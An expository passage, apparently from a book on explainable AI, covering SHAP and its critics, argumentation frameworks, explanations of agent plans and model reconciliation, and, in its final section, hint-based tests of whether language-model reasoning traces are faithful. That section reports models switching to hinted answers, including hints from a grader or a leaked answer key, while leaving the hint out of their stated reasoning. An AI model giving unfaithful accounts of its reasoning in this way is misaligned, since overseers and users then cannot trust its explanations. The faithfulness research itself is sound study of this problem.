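Many developers instead use SHAP, a method that gives each fact a score. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimates Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the facts about one case, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

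The calculation needs a value function, *v*(*S*), which in SHAP is the model's average output when only the facts in *S* are known. Here a return counts as 1 and flying on as 0, and all eight combinations of battery, wind and payload are assumed to be equally likely. The drone returns in five of them, so the average with nothing known is 5/8.

| Facts known about today's flight | Average output |
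|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| High wind | 3/4 |
| Light payload | 1/2 |
| High wind and light payload | 1/2 |
| Low battery, with or without the others | 1 |

We can reveal the three facts one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the average. The credit depends on the order, so a fact's Shapley value is its mean credit over all six orders.

| Order | Battery | Wind | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
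| Battery, wind, payload | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery, payload, wind | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind, battery, payload | +2/8 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Wind, payload, battery | +4/8 | +1/8 | −2/8 |
| Payload, battery, wind | +4/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Payload, wind, battery | +4/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| **Mean** | **0.417** | **0.042** | **−0.083** |

The scores add up to 0.375, which is the gap between today's output of 1 and the average of 5/8. For *n* facts, the score of fact *i* is

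φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

The wind and the payload get non-zero scores because the calculation includes moments when the battery level is still unknown. High wind then makes a return more likely, since even a drone with a charged battery would turn back if its payload were heavy. A light payload makes a return less likely because it rules out that case. Once the battery is known to be low, neither the wind nor the payload affects whether the drone returns, as the first two rows of the table show, so their scores come entirely from flights unlike today's.

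The scores also depend on how common low batteries are. If batteries were low on only one flight in ten, today's scores would be 0.75 for the battery, 0.075 for the wind and −0.15 for the payload. The drone's rule, the facts of the flight and the sufficient reason would not change.

Even the sign of a score can depend on other people's data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that calculates *x*₁ − *x*₂² for a person whose *x*₂ is 4. If other people's values of *x*₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, this person's *x*₂ has a score of −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the score is +12. In both cases, raising *x*₂ would lower the person's result, so they can't tell from the sign which way to change it.

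### The dispute over SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argued that Shapley values are a fundamentally flawed way to explain decisions. They examined all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs whose answer isn't always the same. In 99.67% of these functions, an irrelevant input had a non-zero Shapley value in at least one decision. In 61.72%, an irrelevant input had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one decision, ignoring plus and minus signs.

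These percentages count a function as faulty if the problem occurs in any of its 16 decisions. Across individual decisions, an irrelevant fact outscored a relevant one about 10% of the time and had the highest score of all less than 0.2% of the time. Neither set of figures measures how often this happens in models that people use, because the study gave every possible function equal weight.

The later magazine version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, has a more striking example. A small college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, regardless of their other characteristics. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status therefore determines the prediction, yet its score is exactly zero. Living in a city scores 0.083 and studying science scores −0.5.

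The zero comes from changes that cancel out. The model predicts four or seven activities for arts students outside the honours programme, which raises the overall average to about 1.4. Learning that a student is in the programme lowers this to 1. But non-honours science students take up no activities, so if a student is already known to study science, learning that they are in the programme raises the average from 0.5 to 1. If the model predicted two or three activities for those arts students instead, honours status would have the highest score. Changing the model's predictions for other students would therefore reverse the explanation of a prediction that stayed the same. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows how to construct any number of models in which the only relevant fact scores zero.

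The best defence of Shapley values is that they show how much each fact shifts what someone should expect, averaged over what else they might know, whereas sufficient reasons show which facts settled a decision. Someone who hears only that the wind is high should think a return more likely. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) formally describes a Shapley value as the average amount by which a fact increases the sufficiency of a random set of other facts. But the paper doesn't recommend relying on these scores, and describes necessary and sufficient factors as more transparent and informative.

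Marques-Silva and Huang reasonably reply that advocates had promised more. They quote Strumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true of a feature the model never uses, such as the drone's colour, but false of the wind, which had no influence on today's decision though it would influence others. The mathematics is sound, but a user who reads a score as a fact's importance to this one decision will sometimes be wrong.

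The critics have since narrowed their objection. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, also attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets *v*(*S*) to 1 if the facts in *S* are a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. Today's battery then scores 1, and the wind and payload score 0. With a heavy payload, the battery would score 2/3 and the other two facts 1/6 each.

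Other value functions also give irrelevant facts a score of zero but score the relevant facts differently. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining answers to database queries, proposes sharing one point among the facts in each minimal set that supports an answer. With a heavy payload, that would give the battery 1 and the wind and payload 1/2 each. The paper finds no conceptual reason to prefer either approach. A logical definition of relevance therefore determines which facts should get a nonzero score, but not how large each score should be.

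It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues reported a strong correlation between SHAP's results and contrastive explanations. Létoffé and colleagues measured how well SHAP's ranking of features matched the ranking from their corrected scores, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, but zero for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts such criticisms as guidance for research but objects to abandoning useful methods just because nobody has defined their target perfectly. That is a fair position for a developer looking for suspicious patterns across thousands of predictions. Somebody who wants to overturn a single decision would do better with a contrastive explanation.

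### Reasons for and against

A sufficient reason takes the facts as given, but the drone's operator may doubt that the battery was low. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing such disputes as an argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A program can use this list to work out which arguments to accept without interpreting their content.

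Consider four arguments about the drone:

- **A:** It should fly on, because the survey is unfinished.
- **B:** It should return, because the battery gauge reads low.
- **C:** The gauge is unreliable, because it reads low in cold weather.
- **D:** The gauge is right, because a second sensor agrees with it.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so the program accepts it and rejects C. That removes the only objection to B, so the program accepts B and rejects A. The accepted set is {B, D}, and the drone should return. Without the second sensor there would be no D, so the program would accept C, reject B and accept A, and the drone should fly on.

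If the operator then points out that cold weather also affects the second sensor, C attacks D as well. Every argument now has an attacker, so the program can't begin by accepting an unattacked one. The grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's standards, accepts none of the four. The preferred extension, a less cautious standard, allows either {B, D} or {A, C}, because each set is consistent and attacks every argument that attacks it. The framework can show that the evidence is balanced, but somebody still has to decide what the drone should do.

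Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) surveyed ways of building explanations from such frameworks in *Argumentative XAI*. They argue that the back-and-forth of argument suits explanation, and a framework translates easily into a dialogue. If the operator asks why the drone came back, the system gives B. It gives D, about the second sensor, only if the operator objects that the gauge reads low in the cold.

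In that dialogue the system already has all the arguments. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), by Rago, Li and Toni, treats explanation as a way of resolving a disagreement, with the person and the machine each contributing arguments. An operator could then supply something the system lacked, such as the effect of cold on the second sensor. This lets the person challenge a decision as well as have it explained. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues, as its title states, that AI needs computational argumentation for its decisions to be open to such challenges.

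But someone has to supply the arguments and attacks, and these may not have produced the decision. Čyras and colleagues distinguish systems that reason with arguments from those that use them only for post-hoc explanation. {B, D} could be a plausible post-hoc explanation without being faithful.

### What a computer can prove

A program can find one minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the facts and trying to drop them one at a time. It keeps a fact only if the remaining facts would no longer guarantee the decision without it. For today's flight, it could drop the payload and then the wind, but would have to keep the battery. This takes only one check per fact, but the checks are difficult because each has to prove that no combination of values for the dropped facts could change the decision.

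*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that a program can find all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows fairly slowly with the size of the tree. Explaining neural networks is much harder. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that even when all the contrastive explanations are available, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers can often do it in practice. Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the formula covers every set of facts. The drone has 8 such sets, whereas a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about 10²³⁶.

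Létoffé and colleagues report that for complex models they check a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. Their program, nuSHAP, also estimates the corrected scores, since nobody has found a polynomial-time method for calculating them exactly. For a network that reads digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average per explanation, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower than SHAP on several small datasets. The digit-reading network is tiny compared with a current language model.

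The guarantee is weaker when reasons are computed from a sample of the drone's flights. Suppose the log contains no flight with high wind, a charged battery and a light payload. Every logged flight in high wind then ended in a return, so high wind alone counts as a sufficient reason to return. But the drone would not return in high wind with a charged battery and a light payload, so an operator who relied on this reason would be wrong about those flights.

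A guarantee that covers all possible inputs has a different drawback, because it must also hold for combinations that never occur. A sufficient reason for classifying an image as a particular digit may have to fix hundreds of pixels to rule out bizarre images that no camera would produce. Such a list can be provably correct and still mean nothing to the reader. Minimality doesn't prevent this, since it only ensures that every pixel on the list is necessary.

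Short explanations can be useless too. An operator who has seen the battery gauge learns nothing from a proof that the low battery was sufficient. The proof also leaves out why the designers chose that battery level as the limit, much as MYCIN could print a rule but not the medical reason for it. And the proof would still be valid if the gauge was broken and the battery was full, because it concerns only how the drone responds to its inputs.

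## Explaining an agent's plans and goals

The proof that a low battery made a drone turn back explains a single decision by the facts at that moment. An action that is part of a plan may have other kinds of reasons. For example, a nurse might hand a blood sample to a hospital robot and see it drive away from the laboratory. The robot may be fetching the key card for the laboratory door, which it needs for a later step in its plan. It may have another delivery to make, a goal the nurse hasn't heard about. Or its map may show that the usual corridor is closed, which the nurse doesn't know.

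### What an agent needs to record

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "explainable agency" for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. Its example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission, then reports on it and answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. Langley and colleagues thought this was much harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a film recommendation system might.

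By one definition, an explainable agent can explain how it made its plan, including which alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It can report what it did in as much detail as the listener wants. If events departed from the plan, it can explain how they did and how it adapted. It gives these accounts in familiar terms such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever format its own data takes.

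An execution trace, the record of what an agent observed and did, is not enough to explain its plans. The trace would show that the hospital robot went to reception, but not that it had considered and rejected another route. Langley and colleagues therefore want agents to have an episodic memory that also stores the options they considered, their reasons for choosing between them, and any surprises that changed the plan. The agent must be able to find the relevant part when somebody asks about it. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities.

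### Reading reasons off a goal tree

Some agents already store much of the information needed to explain their behaviour. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps a list of facts about its surroundings (its beliefs), the goals it could pursue (its desires) and the courses of action it has committed to (its intentions). The names come from everyday explanations of human behaviour, but here they refer to data that a program can look up and cite as reasons.

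Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes how a program can work out the reasons for an action from a goal tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, the ways of achieving it branch off below, and single actions are at the bottom. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

- The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
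- A colleague called Ann has free and decent coffee in her office, but she has to be there.
- A shop sells good coffee, which is expensive.

The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. To explain why it fetched the card, the program starts at that action and works up the tree of goals and actions. It collects the goals above the action, the conditions that had to hold, and the conditions that ruled out other options. If another option was available, it adds the agent's preference, which Winikoff calls a valuing.

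The result has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, its own card was available, and Ann was out. It also preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of a full explanation is unnecessary if the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one. Both actions serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the program leaves out everything above the point in the tree where they branch. The two remaining parts are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts.

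Several studies have asked people which parts they find useful. The largest described here, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024), gave 468 people in the UK descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. Some explanations gave the robot's belief, for example that it had prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime". Others gave its goal, gave both, or only restated the action. Participants rated seven explanations of each kind from 1 to 7, so each kind could score up to 49.

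| What the explanation contained | Median score |
|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

The combined explanation came first or tied for first with 64% of participants. The difference between belief and goal explanations was not significant. People with a more positive attitude to the robot rated every kind of explanation as more useful, even those that only restated the action, so these ratings partly measure how much people liked the robot.

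Preferences also vary between groups. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had 19 children and 19 adults compare explanations from a robot that helps people manage type 1 diabetes. The adults preferred explanations that cited goals over those that cited beliefs more strongly than the children did. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and that single-part explanations were too short.

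Winikoff's 2026 study also measured trust. It analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each group received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation at all. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The paper describes the systems as trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate. To find out whether explanations also lower trust when they should, researchers would need to test a faulty system.

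When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. One likely reason for this mixed result is a badly chosen foil, the alternative that the explanation compares with the robot's action. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which was perhaps what people wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

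### Asking a planner why

A planner generates its own sequence of actions, whereas a goal tree contains ways of acting that a programmer wrote in advance. The planner starts from a model of what each action requires, what it changes and how much time or other resources it uses, then searches for a sequence that leads from the current situation to the goal. Fox and colleagues identified six questions that people ask about the resulting plan.

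| Question | What the answer has to contain |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later step or goal that the action supports |
| Why didn't you do what I would have done? | A flaw in the user's alternative, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper? | A comparison by the measure the user cares about |
| Why can't you do that? | The missing condition, or a proof that the goal would become unreachable |
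| Why do I need to replan now? | Something the plan relied on that is no longer true |
| Why don't I need to replan now? | A reason why the surprise doesn't affect the plan |

The first two of DARPA's six questions closely match two of Fox and colleagues' questions. But a planner can answer all of Fox and colleagues' questions without showing when it succeeds, when it fails or when users should trust it.

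Even the simplest question about a long plan can be hard to answer. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, a planner controlling an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network will have to meet high demand without overheating. The planner makes the change while demand is still low because the network will be too heavily loaded to rearrange by evening. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon's readings would probably think the change was a mistake.

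The questions about replanning arise while the agent is carrying out its plan. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that was inspecting a site when it discovered, at time 215, that two points on its map were not connected. Its plan relied on that connection at time 401. The control software kept a list of the facts the plan depended on, so it could identify both the fact that had changed and the step that would fail.

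When users ask why the planner didn't do what they would have done, Fox and colleagues propose trying the user's idea. The program runs the original plan up to the disputed point, inserts the user's action, makes a new plan from there and compares the two plans' costs.

Suppose the hospital robot has to take a sample one floor down. It uses the lift, but the nurse would have sent it down a ramp. The lift is one minute away, the ride takes two, and the drive to the laboratory takes three. The ramp is one minute away in the other direction. Going down it takes five minutes, and the drive from the bottom takes four.

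| What the robot does | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Takes the lift, as planned | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Goes to the ramp, returns to the ward and takes the lift | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 |
| Goes to the ramp and continues down it | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 |

If the nurse's action is "go to the ramp", the planner will undo it, because from the top of the ramp it takes seven more minutes to go back and use the lift, but nine to continue down the ramp. The program would report that the nurse's idea takes eight minutes instead of six. The extra two minutes are only the journey to the ramp and back, so she wouldn't learn how long the ramp takes.

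Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the situation in which the user's action was inserted. The robot then has to find another way, and the comparison is between the costs of two different plans:

*C*_A = *c*(A) + *c*(α₁) + … + *c*(αₖ) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6

*C*_B = *c*(B) + *c*(β₁) + … + *c*(βₖ) = 1 + 5 + 4 = 10

Here A is the planner's action, B is the user's, and the other terms are the costs of the steps that follow each action. The nurse can now see that the ramp is four minutes slower.

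The planner may still return to the original plan by another route. If a two-minute passage leads from the top of the ramp to the lift, the robot can use it and arrive after 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8 minutes. Fox and colleagues therefore let the user insert more actions. The nurse could add "go down the ramp" and get the ten-minute figure. If the planner finds no plan after an insertion, the user's idea may be impossible, but planners are generally poor at proving this. A program that does prove it may have searched every possibility, and such a search is very hard to turn into a short argument.

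Comparing the plans in minutes also assumes that the nurse cares most about time. She may prefer the ramp, even though it is slower, if it shakes the sample less. Fox and colleagues would have a separate program assess both plans by the measure she names. If her plan turns out to be better, the honest explanation is that the planner was optimizing for time.

Comparing how long plans take does not always explain why a planner chose one. Fox and colleagues tested their approach on a standard planning problem with two planetary rovers. The original plan took 53 units of time and used Rover 0 to collect a rock sample. When they made the planner use Rover 1 to collect it, the new plan took 63 units and gave Rover 0 nothing to do. A user would naturally ask why Rover 1 now did everything. The planner could show that using Rover 0 in other ways did not help, but it could not show why. The reason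 was in the problem description. Rover 0 could not reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carried the right camera for the photograph.

### Correcting the user's picture

Comparing costs will not convince a nurse who thinks the robot has the facts wrong, or who has them wrong herself. In 2017 Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, which looks for the difference between what the agent and the user know. The program needs two models, the agent's own and an estimate of what the user believes about the agent and its task. It then searches for the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the agent's plan the best one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the approach in detail.

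In symbols, let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C**(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model. If *M*ₕ is the user's model, a correction *E* counts as a complete explanation when:

*C*(π, *M*ₕ + *E*) = *C**(*M*ₕ + *E*)

Suppose there are three routes from a ward to the laboratory, and the robot takes the garden path.

| Route | Robot's model | Nurse's model | Nurse's model after the explanation |
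|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Closed | 3 minutes | Closed |
| Service tunnel | Flooded (5 minutes when dry) | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Garden path | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

The nurse wrongly thinks that the main corridor is open, the tunnel is dry and the journey through the tunnel takes nine minutes. The program tries correcting one mistake at a time, then two, and so on. Here one correction is enough, because once she learns that the corridor is closed, the garden path becomes the quickest route in her model.

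However, this explanation works only because she is still wrong about the tunnel. If a colleague tells her that it takes five minutes, the garden path will look like a bad choice again. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore distinguish the shortest complete explanation from the shortest one that will still hold whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. Here the longer explanation is that the corridor is closed and the tunnel is flooded. She can keep believing that the tunnel takes nine minutes, because the travel time no longer matters. Listing every difference between the two models would be just as safe, but the list could be very long.

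Sreedharan and colleagues apply the method to Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch by lowering its torso before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this may think tucking the arm wastes time, and may topple the robot by driving it with the arm out. The shortest explanation is that the robot has to tuck its arm to move. If the user later learns that it must also crouch, they may expect a separate crouching action, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The more durable explanation is that the robot has to crouch to move and that tucking its arm makes it crouch.

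Agents can also avoid surprising people by choosing a plan that users already expect, which Sreedharan and colleagues call explicable behaviour. A hospital robot might keep to the corridor, where nobody would wonder why it was there, even though cutting through the staff canteen would save a minute. Unlike model reconciliation, which changes what the user believes, this approach changes what the robot does. It adds a minute to every trip, and it is not always possible, since the robot cannot take the route the nurse expects when the main corridor is closed.

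A method that changes people's beliefs until a plan looks right could also mislead them. Sreedharan and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, a program could falsely tell the nurse that the main corridor takes twenty minutes, and the garden path would look just as sensible to her. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could use the same techniques to lie and deceive, and they discuss how it might do so.

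An explanation that follows the rule can still be false if the robot's map is out of date. A nurse who believes the corridor is closed has less reason to check, so the robot may keep using the garden path long after the corridor has reopened.

The method also assumes that the user reasons perfectly from what they believe, and would notice a better plan if there were one. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that this isn't true of people, but report that studies have found the explanations useful in many situations anyway. The program's estimate of what the user believes can also be wrong. If the estimate includes the closed corridor when the nurse doesn't know about it, the explanation will leave out the one fact she needs.

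### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that acts well but has no explicit plan. A model-free agent learns which actions tend to earn reward in which situations, but not how those actions will change its surroundings. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo et al., 2021) classes such agents as reactive, because they respond to the present situation one action at a time, and contrasts them with deliberative agents, which use a model of the world to plan ahead. A model-free robot might go to reception before the laboratory because this earned more reward in training, without representing the fact that the key card opens the door.

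Researchers can break down an agent's estimate of future reward into parts. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of DARPA-funded experiments on this. In the first, 124 people watched an agent control a tank that had to choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

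Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing the explanation, and at the end they described how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped participants predict decisions more than the maps did, but success varied greatly between decisions. Dodge and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved during the session. Reward bars can show that the agent expects more points from one area than another, but they don't explain why.

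The team then built an agent for a strategy game that learned to predict the next state of the game and searched through possible moves before choosing one. The search tree fully recorded how the agent made each decision, but it was too large to show in a form that people could easily follow. In a study of 22 people, half could explore a version of this tree, and half saw only the agent's immediate options. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the second. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the 11 without it. This shows that people used the richer explanations more, but they also had more to comment on, and comments were counted whether or not they were right.

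A later experiment tested whether people could find an agent's faults. Everyone had the same explanations, but one group also followed a procedure based on the US Army's after-action reviews. They predicted what the agent should do, watched what happened, and then wrote down what it had done and why. People in this group reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They found more of the ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real. The explanations were the same, so the improvement came from how people used them. As in the cognitive forcing experiments, having to think before seeing the answer seems to have helped.

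### A model that someone can inspect

Goal trees, planning and model reconciliation all depend on a model of the task that a program can read and a person can understand. Planning researchers have made these models easier to understand by keeping them separate from the planner. Fox and colleagues quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning it should describe what is possible, not what the planner should choose. A hospital manager can therefore check whether the robot's model has the right doors and corridors without knowing how the planner searches.

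Somebody has to write that model and keep it up to date. This is practical for a hospital's corridors but much less so for everything an office assistant might do. An agent can learn a model instead, as the one in the strategy game did, but its predictions may be wrong, and developers still have to present them so that people can follow them. Agents built on language models often have no separate model of the task.

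Winikoff suggests that his method could be extended to agents without a goal tree by recording their behaviour as a graph and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. The program could then answer the same questions in the same words. But a BDI agent uses its goals to choose what to do, whereas the ascribed beliefs and intentions would be an observer's interpretation. That interpretation could be wrong, just as it would be wrong to think that a robot trained to avoid orange barriers knows when a road is closed.

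## Whether explanations in natural language are true

Winikoff's program explains why an agent fetched its staff card by finding the reasons in the goal tree and then putting them into a sentence. MYCIN similarly translated rules from LISP into English. The resulting sentences may be clumsy or leave something out, but a programmer can check them against the stored reasons.

When somebody asks a language model why it recommended a hotel, it usually has no stored reason to put into words. It generates a reply word by word, as it generates any other text. The recommendation came from a calculation over billions of numerical weights, and the reply comes from a further calculation that may or may not draw on whatever produced the recommendation. The reply will probably read well either way. Explanations are now usually generated this way, so fluent wording no longer suggests that there was a reason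 behind it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the office manager gives her agent a list of four hotels in Lisbon. It picks the Aurora and explains that this hotel is close to the client's office and has good reviews. Both statements are true, but the agent picks the first hotel on the list no matter how she shuffles them. When she reverses the list, it picks the Miramar and praises that hotel's location and reviews instead.

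*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. The agent's explanation is plausible but not faithful, although all its claims about the hotel are true. "I chose it because it was first on your list" would be faithful, but would convince few people that the agent had chosen well.

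Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. The program learns what a person would say, but nothing ensures that its explanations match the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because the judge would believe it and act on it.

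People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. If they understood the model well enough to judge that, they would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people is not necessarily faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these maps because the sensible-looking ones would accompany the right answers, even though every map would be unfaithful.

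Jacovi and Goldberg are also cautious about models that supposedly explain themselves. Researchers treated attention, a part of many language models that weights some words more heavily than others, as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on that view. Rudin's argument for interpretable models applies more safely to a short list of rules than to a neural network with a readable component. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because all explanations simplify. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and on which tasks.

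People who use language models today may see any of three kinds of explanation:

- a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer
- a summary of that trace
- a justification that a model writes after the answer.

Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' traces. For their own experiment, they took answers from DeepSeek R1, had a second model summarise its traces, and had a third write justifications for the answers, which it had not produced. Summarising a trace can introduce errors, and the trace may already misdescribe the model's calculation.

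Researchers often treat reasoning traces as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems did so.

### Adding a hint

Reversing the hotel list is a simple version of the best-known test of faithfulness, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one experiment, they gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose the answer in that position for a new question. Even when that answer was wrong, the models wrote detailed reasons for it and did not mention the pattern.

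Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later form of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Young reports that Anthropic researchers ran the test in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

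Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It varied with the kind of hint but had little to do with model size.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
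| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have improved. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging them was looser, and the model may have changed between the tests. Scoring the same traces by a different method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far to believe a model's explanations in general.

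A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the traces and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times and never used such a word in its answer. The search probably overstates how often traces acknowledge hints, because its terms included common words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which a trace may contain for other reasons.

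Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. The models sometimes answered yes to both, which cannot be correct, and argued coherently for each answer. The researchers attribute such pairs to a bias towards one answer, which the model then rationalises.

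### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning trace. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut traces short or added mistakes to them, and found that models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and not at all for others.

Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in total if three boxes hold four each and five more are loose. It writes "3 × 4 = 12" and answers 17. A researcher changes the 12 to 15, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. If the model answers 20, the written step affected the answer. If it answers 17 without comment, it probably did not need the step. It may also correct the mistake explicitly.

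Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a mistake in this way more than 21,000 times with Gemma-2-9B, a small model. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for harder reasoning problems. They had altered only numbers in the mathematics questions and only statements in the others, so they ran a further comparison to separate the effect of the kind of mistake from that of the task's difficulty. Altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in difficult arithmetic, while altered statements did so only 6.5% of the time in school mathematics, so difficulty mattered far more than the kind of mistake.

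This is good evidence that traces affect the answers to hard problems, at least in small models. Jia and Mu caution that this does not make the traces faithful, because a step can affect the answer without describing everything that produced it.

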